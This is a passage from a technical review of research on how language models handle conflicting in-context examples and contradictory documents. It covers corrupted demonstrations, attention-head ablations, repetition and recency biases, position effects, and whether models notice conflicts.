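*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar override in newer models when every example had the same label. The models had to label descriptions as "dog" or "cat", and all eight examples were labelled "cat". According to the logit lens, the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B favoured "dog" for nearly every description of a dog, but by layer 14 the model favoured it for none of them. Qwen3-8B got none of the dogs right when all eight examples were labelled "cat", but 42% when one of the eight was labelled "dog".

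Liu argues that models treat the labels in the examples as the complete list of possible answers. If rules work in a similar way, much of the effect of one multiplication example may come from adding multiplication to the list of possible rules. That would help explain why seven examples don't outweigh it. This is a guess, because none of these experiments tested it on rules.

### Two rules in the middle layers and a late choice

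To trace a conflict with no prior behind it, Jiao and colleagues started with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect some property of the input from a model's internal numbers. For a layer $\ell$, it computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_\ell + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. There was one probe per layer for each operator. The researchers trained the probes for an operator on 600 prompts, half of which used it in at least one of their four examples.

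When all four examples showed addition, the addition probes gave high readings and the other probes gave low ones. When one example changed to multiplication, the multiplication readings rose well above their baseline. Both signals emerged in the early and middle layers, roughly layers 5 to 20, and then levelled off. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the models encode both rules and that the two rules compete.

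The probes support only the first half of that claim. They were trained to detect whether an operator occurs anywhere in the examples, and in a quarter of the positive cases it occurred just once. The multiplication probe would also give a positive result if the model read 3 ◇ 4 = 12 as multiplication and then treated it as an error.

The logit lens gives better evidence of competition, because it detects only information already in a form the model can turn into output. For this test, the researchers asked the model which operation the question mark stood for, so that the answer would be a single word. Neither operator had any measurable probability in the early layers, but both appeared in the last few. At the final layer shown, the correct operator had a probability of 0.39 and the corrupted one 0.22, compared with 0.53 and zero when all the examples agreed.

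The examples favoured the correct operator three to one, and an ideal learner who expected one example in ten to be wrong would favour it by 81 to 1. The model favoured it by less than two to one. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) reports a related result. When prompts mixed several tasks, with 20 examples of each, models gave some probability to the answer for every task, but the probabilities were unequal.

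Jiao and colleagues propose two phases based on the probe and lens results. In "conflict creation", the early and middle layers take in the corrupted rule. In "conflict resolution", the late layers choose between the rules, sometimes wrongly. The timing of the choice is less certain than this suggests. The middle layers could make the choice but store it in a form the lens can't read, so that it shows up only in the late layers.

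### What removing heads achieves

The researchers then looked for heads responsible for each phase. They noticed that the same corruption did more damage in some positions than in others, although every example carried equal evidence, so some heads must treat the positions unequally. For each head and each position $p$ they computed a vulnerability score, $A^{(p)} \times S^{(p)}$. $A^{(p)}$ is the average attention from the token just before the answer to the tokens of example $p$. $S^{(p)}$ is the relative change in the head's output $\mathbf{o}$ when that example becomes corrupted:

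$$S^{(p)} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{o}_{\text{corrupt}} - \mathbf{o}_{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{o}_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

An attention head scores high if it attends strongly to one position and its output changes a lot when the example there changes. In Qwen3-4B, these high-scoring heads, called vulnerability heads, were mostly in the early and middle layers.

For the late phase, the researchers passed each head's output through the unembedding matrix by itself to measure how far it pushes the prediction towards the correct operator and away from the corrupted one. The susceptibility score is how much that push shrinks when one example is corrupt. A head that adds 2 points in favour of addition with clean examples, and 0.5 with one bad example, would score 1.5. The heads with high scores, called susceptible heads, were mostly in the last layers.

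Neither score shows whether a head causes errors. To test this, the researchers switched off (ablated) the top 5, 8 or 10 heads of each kind and measured accuracy on the corrupted sums again. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy for 5, 8 and 10 heads, in that order.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6, 4.9, 8.5 | 10.3, 8.4, 8.2 | −0.9, −2.3, −4.7 |
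| Qwen3-4B | 1.9, 0.9, 1.6 | 1.6, 1.9, 1.9 | −0.4, −2.1, −4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0, 11.1, 8.2 | 0.9, 4.3, 1.3 | −0.7, −2.2, −4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9, 4.6, 2.0 | 1.3, 2.0, 1.4 | −0.9, −2.6, −4.9 |

The comparison with random heads is the strongest part of this evidence. Removing random heads always lowered accuracy, while removing the chosen ones almost always raised it. But the gains are mostly small. The improvements of over 10% that Jiao and colleagues emphasise occur in 2 of the 24 results for chosen heads. The median is about 2%, and the individual results have error margins of 0.7 to 1.6 points.

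These gains are also relative. If a model fell by the average 16 points, from 90% to 74%, it would need a gain of about 22% to recover fully. So removing these heads usually repairs only a small part of the damage.

Qwen3-4B is an awkward case because it never gained as much as 2%, even though the researchers illustrate both kinds of head with this model and 81% of its new errors followed the corrupted rule. It may have had less to recover, since it solved almost every sum when the examples were clean.

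Other checks suggest that the heads do play a role in conflict. Removing the top 10 susceptible heads identified in the invented-word task raised the models' accuracy on sums by 3.8% on average. In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the top 20 susceptible heads were the same in both tasks, compared with 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads. Removing vulnerability heads reduced the variation in damage between positions by 12% to 23%.

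Ablation results can be misleading. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested the method on GPT-2 small and found that a natural way to code switching off a head acts after the model has mixed the heads' outputs together. The five heads identified this way as important were all outside the top five when Huang switched heads off correctly. Accuracy is also a poor measure near 0% or 100%, because a model can become much less confident without changing its answer. Even with the correct method, removing the top five heads for a copying task did about two-thirds as much harm on an unrelated arithmetic task as on the copying task, so it was unclear whether those heads were specific to copying.

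Huang also recommends comparing the chosen heads with others from the same layers. This would usefully add to Jiao and colleagues' comparison with random heads, because their two kinds of head are concentrated in different parts of the model.

Switching heads off and transplanting their outputs can also lead to different conclusions. In Pythia-1B, Liu inserted the outputs of four heads from a prompt with correct labels into the all-"cat" run, which restored 88% of the lost probability of "dog". Yet zeroing the heads that seemed to push hardest towards "cat" did not reduce the effect, and it lowered accuracy with balanced labels. A few heads can therefore be enough to restore the right answer even though no single head is essential to the wrong one. If conflicts between rules are spread across heads in the same way, removing 5 or 10 of them was unlikely to achieve much.

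Another approach is to replace attention. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared pairs of models trained on the same text, one with attention (Pythia) and one with a state-space design that carries a running summary forward (Mamba). Each model read a text with a planted falsehood, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and Mamba in 566. Pythia also repeated it more often in the other four pairs, but the result for the smallest pair means little because those two models often couldn't read the planted line. The difference held for facts that both models knew. However, the test set one false statement against what the models had learned in training, rather than against other examples in the context. A model that is less easily swayed by its context might also learn less from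 good examples.

### Do larger and reasoning models behave the same way?

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment of Jiao and colleagues on models above 8 billion parameters, or looked for vulnerability heads and susceptible heads in models that large. In their experiment, a single bad example misled all four models even though they were instructed to think step by step and the two Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, in which they write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

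But some of the loss in the Qwen3 models may come from the set-up. The researchers limited each response to 2,048 tokens and, when no answer was marked, took the last number in the text as the answer. Contradictory examples could well lead to longer reasoning, and a model that reached the limit while trying out multiplication would be counted as having answered with it. This would affect the Llama models less, because they have no thinking mode, yet 71% of Llama-3.2-3B's new errors still followed the corrupted rule.

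The probe and logit lens tests provide little evidence about written reasoning, because the researchers asked for the operator in one word. They also measured Qwen3-4B's uncertainty about each next token as it reasoned through the sums. One corrupted example raised the average from 0.095 to 0.116 nats. Masking the top five vulnerability heads lowered it to 0.115, and masking the top five susceptible heads lowered it to 0.112, so most of the extra uncertainty remained.

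*Patterns Over Principles* (2025) is the closest thing to a replication. It tested whether models can infer rules in arithmetic, ciphers and list operations when some of the examples are noisy. Accuracy changed only slightly, but individual answers were unstable. In one case, only 70% of the answers stayed consistent even though accuracy did not change. Noise can turn right answers wrong and wrong answers right in equal numbers, leaving average accuracy the same, so the small change in accuracy does not necessarily contradict the 16-point loss.

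Studies of reasoning models given other kinds of bad input offer little reason to think that reasoning solves the problem. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 open models and found that reasoning-tuned ones detected contradictory premises more often than the rest. They were still far from reliable, and the position of the contradiction also mattered. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) added noise to agents' tasks and tool outputs, and found that thinking models were less robust than non-thinking ones in most scenarios. Some produced explanations that made the noise seem reasonable, and a model could do the same with an incorrect sum.

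*Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested ways to protect reasoning models from distracting material in their context. Better prompts, ordinary fine-tuning and automated tidying of the context brought no real improvement. Training helped when it rewarded models for identifying the useful information as well as for answering correctly. Distracting material differs from contradictory examples, so this is only a hint of what might work against them.

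### Can anyone say which cue a model really uses?

Even when a model answers a conflict correctly every time, it may be unclear why. Suppose an input gives a shop's refund period as thirty days three times, and later as fourteen days once. The right answer is fourteen. A model could get it by taking the latest value, or by taking the rarest one, which would work if outdated statements tend to have been repeated.

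Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, built an artificial language in which these two rules give the same answer in every training document. Each document assigns values to attributes of various things. For the attribute in the query, it states an old value several times and then a new value once. The researchers varied the number of repeats and the distance between the update and the query, which made 25 settings. For each setting, they trained three transformers of 26 million parameters that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. All 75 networks reached at least 99.9% accuracy. The conflicts are between facts, not worked examples, and the answer is always in the text.

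To separate the two rules, the researchers edited test documents. They kept the first copy of the old value and changed the other copies to the new one. In the shop example, "thirty, thirty, thirty, fourteen" becomes "thirty, fourteen, fourteen, fourteen". The last statement is the same as before, so the right answer is still fourteen, and so are the length of the text and the position of the last statement. But the rarest value is now thirty. The effect of the edit is

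$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_{\text{edited}}(30)}{p_{\text{edited}}(14)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{original}}(30)}{p_{\text{original}}(14)}$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, the edit has pushed the network towards the value that is now rare. If it is negative, the extra copies of fourteen have made fourteen more likely, as expected if the network prefers repeated values. For a network that uses only recency, $\Delta$ should be close to zero. The result for each network is the share of 400 edited documents in which $\Delta$ was positive.

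This share often depended on the random seed. In 13 of the 25 settings, it differed by more than 30 percentage points between the three networks, and in the most extreme case the shares were 10%, 48% and 98%. A researcher with only the first of these networks would have concluded that repetition strengthens an answer, and one with only the last would have concluded the opposite, both with overwhelming statistical significance. Testing more documents wouldn't have reduced this uncertainty, because it came from differences between training runs.

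Liao and Liang attribute this to the training objective. Both rules predict every training document equally well, so training favours neither, and small accidents determine which one the model follows. Even the length of training matters. In one network, accuracy was perfect from step 5,000 on, but the share was 34% at step 10,000, 86% at 12,000 and 94% at the end.

Some results did replicate. Averaged over all runs with the same number of repeats, the share rose from 48% with three copies of the old value to 96% with twelve, then fell to 88% with sixteen, largely because of one seed. More repeats also made the networks learn to look up values sooner, after about 4,200 to 6,100 steps with three copies but only about 400 with twelve. Before that, many networks copied whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end. In 32 of the 75 runs, networks tested at this stage seemed to strongly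 prefer repeated values, even though they couldn't yet look anything up.

So a claim that a model relies on recency, or on repetition, needs a test in which the cues disagree. Even then, the claim holds only for one trained model at one stage of its training, unless other runs show the same thing. The ablation results have the same limit. The loss of accuracy that Jiao and colleagues measured in their four models is not in doubt, but each model came from a single training run. Another run on the same data might produce a model that relies on different heads or favours the majority more strongly.

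It is less clear how far the result applies to large models. Liao and Liang argue that it depends on whether the cues always agree in training, not on the model's size. In ordinary text, the cues usually agree, but not always. Newer statements are often rarer, but sometimes a correction is repeated everywhere and the old error survives in one place. A large model's training data contains many such exceptions, and these may be enough to determine which cue it uses. The experiment didn't include training data in which the cues sometimes disagree, so it can't show how many exceptions would be enough.

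## Does the most repeated version win?

The most repeated version usually wins, at least when the conflict is about facts. In the small networks that Liao and Liang trained, the effect of repetition depended on the random seed, but models trained on ordinary text mostly favour the version that appears more often. How strongly they favour it varies enormously. Nearly all of this evidence comes from contradictory statements of fact, where the model can copy the answer from the text, rather than from contradictory worked examples.

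### Three invented answers in one document

Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, separated repetition from other cues by varying each one independently. They took about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text and inserted sentences that gave three incompatible answers to a question such as "What is the capital of Xaltruvia?" They invented the country and the three answers, Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith, so no model already had an answer and none of the three was correct. Each answer appeared once, twice or five times. They also varied the order of the answers, their place in the document, the distance between them, and whether the surrounding article was on a related subject (capital cities) or an unrelated one (Formula One).

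They reported the effect of each cue as an odds ratio, which is the number by which the cue multiplies an answer's odds. An answer's odds are the probability that it is chosen divided by the probability that it isn't. Suppose the three answers start out equally likely, each with a one in three chance, or odds of 1 to 2. If stating one of them five times has an odds ratio of 2.3, its odds rise to about 1.2 to 1, a 54% chance. If the ratio is 63, its odds rise to about 32 to 1, a 97% chance.

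Those are the lowest and highest results for five copies when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the three names. They also let the models write an answer and looked at the replies that gave a single name. The table shows odds ratios relative to an answer that appears once.

| Model | Two copies (probabilities) | Five copies (probabilities) | Five copies (written answers) |
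|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.9 | 21.2 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 5.6 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.5 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.8 | 25.9 | 181.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.3 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.8 | 12.3 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4 | 63.1 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.6 | 2.3 | 138.5 |

Every model favoured a version more when it was repeated, but the effect doesn't seem to depend on the number of copies in any simple way. By the probability measure, the second copy often produced most of the increase, and two models favoured a version slightly less with five copies than with two.

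Llama-3.3-70B had the second-highest ratio of the eight models when it wrote its answers, but the probability figures make it look nearly immune to repetition, which would fit the idea that larger models resist it. The two measures gave the same answer only 68% of the time on average, so a claim about which models resist repetition depends heavily on the measure used. Written answers are closer to what a user would see.

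The range from 2.3 to 63 also exaggerates the difference between models. Both figures are for an answer that comes first, when all the answers are bunched at the start of an unrelated article. For other arrangements, the regression multiplies the basic ratio by adjustments. When the answers are spaced evenly through an article on a related subject, which is more like a set of retrieved passages, the ratio falls from 63 to about 9 for Llama-3.1-8B and rises from 2.3 to about 3 for Llama-3.3-70B. The figure of 3 is rough because one of the adjustments for the larger model is within the noise.

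The effect doesn't depend on nonsense words. In another version, the question was who won the 2025 Eurovision Song Contest, and the candidates were France, Sweden and Italy. Five copies gave odds ratios of 23 to 56 in the three open models tested on this version.

Kurfalı and Östling also tested four OpenAI models, using only their written answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano behaved much like the open models, with odds ratios of 28 and 10 for five copies. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently identified the contradiction in the first 50 documents and usually refused to pick an answer. The researchers stopped testing these two models after those 50, partly to save money, so they did not measure how repetition affects them when they do choose.

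### Other cues that compete with repetition

Position affected which answer most models picked, but the direction of the effect varied. When all the answers were at the start of the document, putting an answer third instead of first cut its odds of being picked to about an eighth in Llama-3.1-8B but raised them sixfold in Qwen2.5-32B. When the answers were near the end with some text between them, the effect in Llama-3.1-8B reversed, and coming third multiplied an answer's odds by about 14. In that layout, Gemma-2-27B picked the last answer 96% of the time.

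Even the sound or spelling of a made-up name affected the models' choices. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Dralveth over Zequarith as the capital of Xaltruvia by a factor of about 12. Qwen2.5-32B also disfavoured Zequarith as a capital but slightly favoured it as the name of a biological genus. These preferences can be as strong as the effect of repetition, and a developer would be unlikely to predict them.

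Language is another such cue. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, put two conflicting names into collections of real news articles, each name in a different language. For example, an English article might name John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of an invented band, while a Chinese article named John Ashwren. They then swapped the languages. If a model switched names but stayed with the same language, the language had presumably determined its answer.

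That happened in fewer than one in ten pairs of documents. When it did, the 12 models strongly disfavoured Russian, although they could find names in Russian text when nothing contradicted them. Many also favoured the language of the question, so users asking in German and in Turkish may get different answers from the same documents.

### Is a paraphrase as good as a second source?

Paraphrases add no more evidence than exact copies, which are easy for a system to remove, but they are harder to catch. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) compared paraphrases with independent documents using GroupQA. This dataset contains 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 web documents that support one side or the other.

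Naphade first recorded each model's answer without documents. Then, on a random subset of 200 questions, the model received up to ten documents that all opposed that answer. In one condition the documents were distinct, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single document. Across four models, distinct documents flipped the answer on 63% to 68% of questions and paraphrases on 70% to 77%. But when the answer flipped, it took an average of 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents.

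These results are compatible because the second average leaves out every question on which the model never changed its answer. Suppose distinct documents flip the answers to 65 questions out of 100, after 1.4 documents on average. Paraphrases might flip the same 65 just as quickly, plus nine more that take six paraphrases each. Paraphrases would then have both a higher flip rate and a higher average, about 2.0. The actual results partly fit this pattern. With one or two documents, distinct ones flipped more of Llama-3.1-70B's answers, but with larger numbers, paraphrases flipped more.

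Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect in psychology, where people rate statements as more truthful after hearing them repeatedly. The result calls for caution because the average question in GroupQA has only about four or five documents on each side, whereas a model can generate any number of paraphrases. If some questions ran out of distinct documents, the paraphrases had more chances to flip the answer. Also, with only one document in the context, nothing is repeated, so any difference at that point must come from the rewording or the choice of document.

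In both conditions, the documents also agreed with each other and contradicted the model's prior. Naphade ran another test that started with one document on each side and then added more to one side. The models needed more documents to change their answers and changed them less often, and extra paraphrases soon made little difference. Distinct documents now influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did. The smaller models didn't show this consistently, and paraphrases still worked better in some cases. For a system that retrieves both sides of a dispute, this test is more relevant than the earlier one, where answers flipped more often.

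The order of two opposing documents had a small effect. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document that agreed with it came first. This is a primacy effect, whereas many models favored the last answer in Kurfalı and Östling's documents when it was near the end.

Documents also seem to matter less to larger models. Naphade measured how far the documents shifted the probability of "yes" in ten Llama and Qwen models, and fitted the curve

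$$\text{shift} = 0.180 \cdot x^{-0.097}$$

where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. It predicts an average shift of 18 percentage points for a model with 1 billion parameters and 12 points for one with 70 billion. So the decline is gradual, and size accounts for only about half of the variation between models.

A more dramatic comparison in the same paper is hard to believe. The paper reports an average shift of 0.7 points for Llama-3.1-70B, a tenth of the figure for the much smaller DeepSeek-R1-8B. But the curve predicts 12 points for a model of Llama's size, and Llama changed its answer on 12% of all the questions. The 0.7 figure is very close to the change in Llama's average probability of "yes", which rose from 68.1% to 68.8%. Shifts towards "yes" and "no" cancel out in that average, so it is a poor measure of how far individual answers moved.

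When nothing in the context conflicts, repetition may have no effect. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave four models of 1 to 12 billion parameters up to five documents about invented events, all supporting the same answer. Copies and paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve accuracy, while documents from different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, improved it by 17% to 47%. The gain remained when the researchers kept only questions whose answer did not appear verbatim in any of the documents.

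A likely explanation is that a model given only one answer just has to understand the text, which a second description of the event can make easier but another copy can't. When the context contains rival answers, the model has to choose between them, and how often each appears can affect its choice. Repetition can even lead a model to prefer an unreliable source to a credible one, though *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced repetition bias by 78% in conflicts between government and social-media sources.

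### Do models notice the conflict?

Users could allow for repetition bias if they knew that the model's sources disagreed, but models often don't mention it. In *Conflict Blindness*, a talk about this research, Kurfalı distinguishes this failure from hallucination, in which the context doesn't support the answer. When a model leaves out conflicting evidence, someone who checked the cited passage would still find exactly what the model reported.

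When asked about the Xaltruvia documents, the models gave a single answer in 83% of replies, mentioned more than one in 14%, and declined to answer or expressed uncertainty in 3%. Kurfalı and Östling say the models almost always fail to signal uncertainty. That is fair for Gemma-2-9B, which gave a single answer 98% of the time, but too strong for the largest open models. Llama-3.3-70B mentioned more than one answer in 31% of replies, and Qwen2.5-32B mentioned more than one or declined to answer in 35%.

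The prompt in the later multilingual study included the instruction "Answer with only the full name", and reporting two names would arguably have disobeyed it. When the two articles were in different languages, GPT-5.2 gave both names in none of 2,400 attempts with about 1,000 words of news text, and in 13 of 2,400 with 25,000 words. This seems much worse than the earlier result from a much weaker model, but the instruction may explain the difference.

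Östling and Kurfalı repeated the short version without that sentence. GPT-5.2 had given both names in 2 of 3,000 attempts, counting documents in one language as well as two. It now gave both in 1,113, or 37%. The much smaller GPT-5-nano went from 1 to 367, but gave both only 12 times when the text was 25,000 words long. So a good deal of GPT-5.2's apparent failure to notice the contradiction came from following a formatting instruction, though it still gave a single name 63% of the time without that instruction. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning setting, and GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model.

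Models are much better at detecting a conflict when asked to look for one. In GroupQA, they detected it 89.8% of the time. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini-3.5-Flash a claim with a set of documents and asked whether each document supported or contradicted it. The model caught 90% of the conflicts and was right in 98% of the cases without one.

Contradictions are harder to detect when noticing them takes some reasoning. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model that checked pairs of passages found 67% of the contradictions in WikiContradict, a set of real disagreements within Wikipedia. It found 75% of the explicit ones but only 54% of those that required some reasoning. In a separate test, surrounding a contradiction with five consistent claims barely reduced detection but led to more false alarms.

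Liu and colleagues also measured what models do when asked to answer a question. They split each response into single claims and counted those that some of the documents supported and others contradicted, excluding claims that acknowledged the disagreement. On 100 contested questions, about half of the claims from GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B had unacknowledged evidence against them.

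Telling the models to be balanced hardly helped. The share for GPT-5.4-Mini fell from 51.3% to 50.2% with the most insistent prompt, and for Qwen3-32B it rose from 53.9% to 55.8%. The measure may be somewhat harsh, because splitting a response into claims can separate a statement from the qualification in the next sentence. Even so, if models can detect nine conflicts in ten when asked, a general instruction to be balanced evidently doesn't make them check for conflicts.

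### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models are probably better at pointing out conflicts between retrieved passages, but they still often leave them out. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) scored models on whether their answers stated that the passages conflicted. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 44.3, compared with 29.8 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

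Naphade found that reasoning changed the probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point on average. However, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning only after the model had answered, and a model may justify what it has already written. This weakens the evidence that reasoning has little effect. When Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, it named the right one on only 26% of questions.

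More recent models show a similar gap when they answer from memory. Benchmarks such as ConfRAG put the conflicting passages in the input, but *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models without any passages. It used 1,094 obscure facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa's birthday was 26 or 27 August. With reasoning switched on, the best of 32 models, Kimi-K3, gave both accounts 52% of the time, and Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 did so about 50% of the time. All three almost always gave at least one documented account, so their incomplete answers usually left out one account rather than both.

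Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in a web corpus supported each account. Models tended to give the more common account, and they were more likely to give both when more documents supported the rarer one. The count can only approximate what each model saw in training, but the pattern suggests that repetition in training data matters much as repetition in the context does.

These results don't settle why a model that can detect a conflict doesn't mention it. Kurfalı lists three possibilities: the model never represents the conflict, it represents the conflict early and then loses it, or it keeps the conflict but something like repetition overrides it. The probability measurements by Jiao and colleagues fit the third best, because both rules were still competing at the final layer. But those measurements came from a small model choosing between arithmetic rules, and the same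 test on contradictory facts could give a different result.

### What about repeated worked examples?

There is much less evidence on whether repeating a demonstration gives it more influence. Naphade cites Min and colleagues as finding something like the illusory truth effect in in-context learning. But Min and colleagues changed whether the labels were correct, not how often an example appeared.

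Two papers from 2023 did repeat demonstrations, but for other purposes. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* started with one demonstration repeated many times, then gradually introduced random changes until the prompt resembled an ordinary set of examples. It aimed to find out how far in-context learning comes from self-reinforcement, in which a pattern that has already recurred in a text becomes more likely to recur again. The paper gives a reason to expect that copies would matter, but it doesn't test them against contrary examples.

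*Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning* (2023) proposed repeating examples to improve results. A language model reads from left to right, so its internal representation of the first example can't include information from the later ones. The paper's method copies every example except the first and puts the copies at the front. With three examples, the input changes from $d_1 d_2 d_3$ to $d_2 d_3 d_1 d_2 d_3$, followed by the query, so each of the original examples has all the others before it. Since nearly every example appears twice, this hardly changes the balance between the two sides of a conflict.

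Repetition could well have less effect for rules than for facts. If five sentences name Dralveth as the capital, the model can copy the answer from any of them, but eight copies of 3 ◇ 4 = 12 don't contain the answer to 5 ◇ 2.

On the other hand, a single multiplication example was enough to mislead the models that Jiao and colleagues tested, so copies of it might do more harm. A direct test would give a model seven different addition examples and eight copies of that multiplication example, then replace the copies with eight different multiplication examples. A model that treated the copies as one piece of evidence would keep adding in the first case and might switch to multiplication in the second. A model that multiplied equally often in both cases would be counting the copies as if they were independent examples. This matters for agent memory, where the error propagation that Xiong and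 colleagues described produces near-copies without any attacker.

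## Does the latest example win?

Late examples often have more influence than early ones, but not in every model, and much of the evidence comes from examples that don't contradict each other.

### The last label in the prompt

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 four film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and asked it to label another. In the 2.7-billion-parameter version, changing only the order of the four reviews could raise accuracy from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%.

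They traced this partly to majority-label bias, a preference for the label that appears most often in the examples, and partly to recency bias. After two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, the model strongly preferred "negative". After three positive reviews and one negative, it still answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. On factual prompts such as "Obama was born in", the model repeated the answer from the first of four examples 8.5 percentage points more often than it should have, and from the last one 16.1 points more often.

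These reviews don't contradict each other, though. A bad review labelled "negative" supports the same rule as three good ones labelled "positive", so GPT-3 was repeating a recent answer rather than following a recent rule. In the diamond sums, the same bias would favour 11, the answer to the last worked line, but it wouldn't favour addition over multiplication.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias and divides it out. They replaced the new review with "N/A", which should give each label a probability of 50%. With one pair of examples, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. The corrected score for each label $y$ is

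$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid \text{examples, review})}{p(y \mid \text{examples, "N/A"})}$$

and the system picks the label with the highest score. If a real review gets 60% for "positive", the scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative". Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples on several GPT-2 and GPT-3 models and found that large differences between orders remained even after calibration. A good order for one model could also be a bad one for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion one. The orders' scores on the largest GPT-3 model and the 2.7-billion version had a correlation of only 0.05.

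Lu and colleagues found that the best arrangement of positive and negative labels varied from model to model, apparently at random. A simple recency account does not easily explain this, because if every model favoured the last label to a similar degree, the same arrangements should have helped or hurt all of them. Under most bad orders, the model gave almost every input the same label. Lu and colleagues therefore had the model generate its own test inputs, then kept the orders under which its answers were spread most evenly over the labels. This improved results by an average of 13% in relative terms over 11 tasks.

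Neither team found that adding examples reliably solved the problem, but their context windows were small. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that shuffling matters less with many more examples in the context, although grouping examples with the same label lowers performance. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, compared five random orders of the same examples, using up to 128 of them. As the number of examples grew, results varied less between orders for classification but more for problems with written-out reasoning. Chung, Liu and colleagues also point out that two problems can look alike but need different methods, so their worked solutions may suggest incompatible steps. An agent that retrieves past procedures probably faces a task closer to these problems than to classifying film reviews.

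### Why a transformer might favour the start or the end

Because each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens (causal attention), early tokens have an advantage that builds up over the layers. Suppose there are three tokens and every attention head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. After one layer, each token has a one-third share in the third token's list of numbers. After two layers, the first token's share is

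$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{11}{18}$$

or 61%, compared with 28% for the second token and 11% for the third. The first token gains because it also reaches the third one by way of the second. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a network with attention alone, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added.

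Real models behave differently, mainly because the residual stream carries each token's existing list forward. If half of each list carries over unchanged at every layer, the shares in the toy example become 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token has the least influence. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) derived this U-shape for long inputs and found it in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. After training, the model kept the same broad shape, with added spikes at the boundaries between documents.

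Position encoding can also favour the end. One method, ALiBi, subtracts from each attention score a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens. Rotary encoding, the more common method, rotates the numbers that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects. In its account, causal attention shifts influence towards the start, while the carried-over lists and any encoding that favours nearby tokens shift it towards the end. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its predictions were much closer to the measured influence of each token than those of Wu and colleagues' theory. But rotary encoding need not favour recent tokens, because its effect also depends on the tokens' content, according to *LLM Biases* (2026).

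These theories offer only a limited explanation of how models use demonstrations, because they measure how strongly the output responds to each token, not which example the model follows. The peak at the end in Chowdhury's derivation is also at the very last token, which is part of the query. It extends to the last example only if position encoding or training spreads it backwards.

Attention sinks are another poor guide to which example a model follows, because a head can attend mostly to the first token without following the first example. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, and it usually goes to the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that in inputs of 4,096 tokens, the first token often received over half of the last token's attention in all but the two lowest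 layers. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this is useful because it stops the model from mixing the tokens' information too much.

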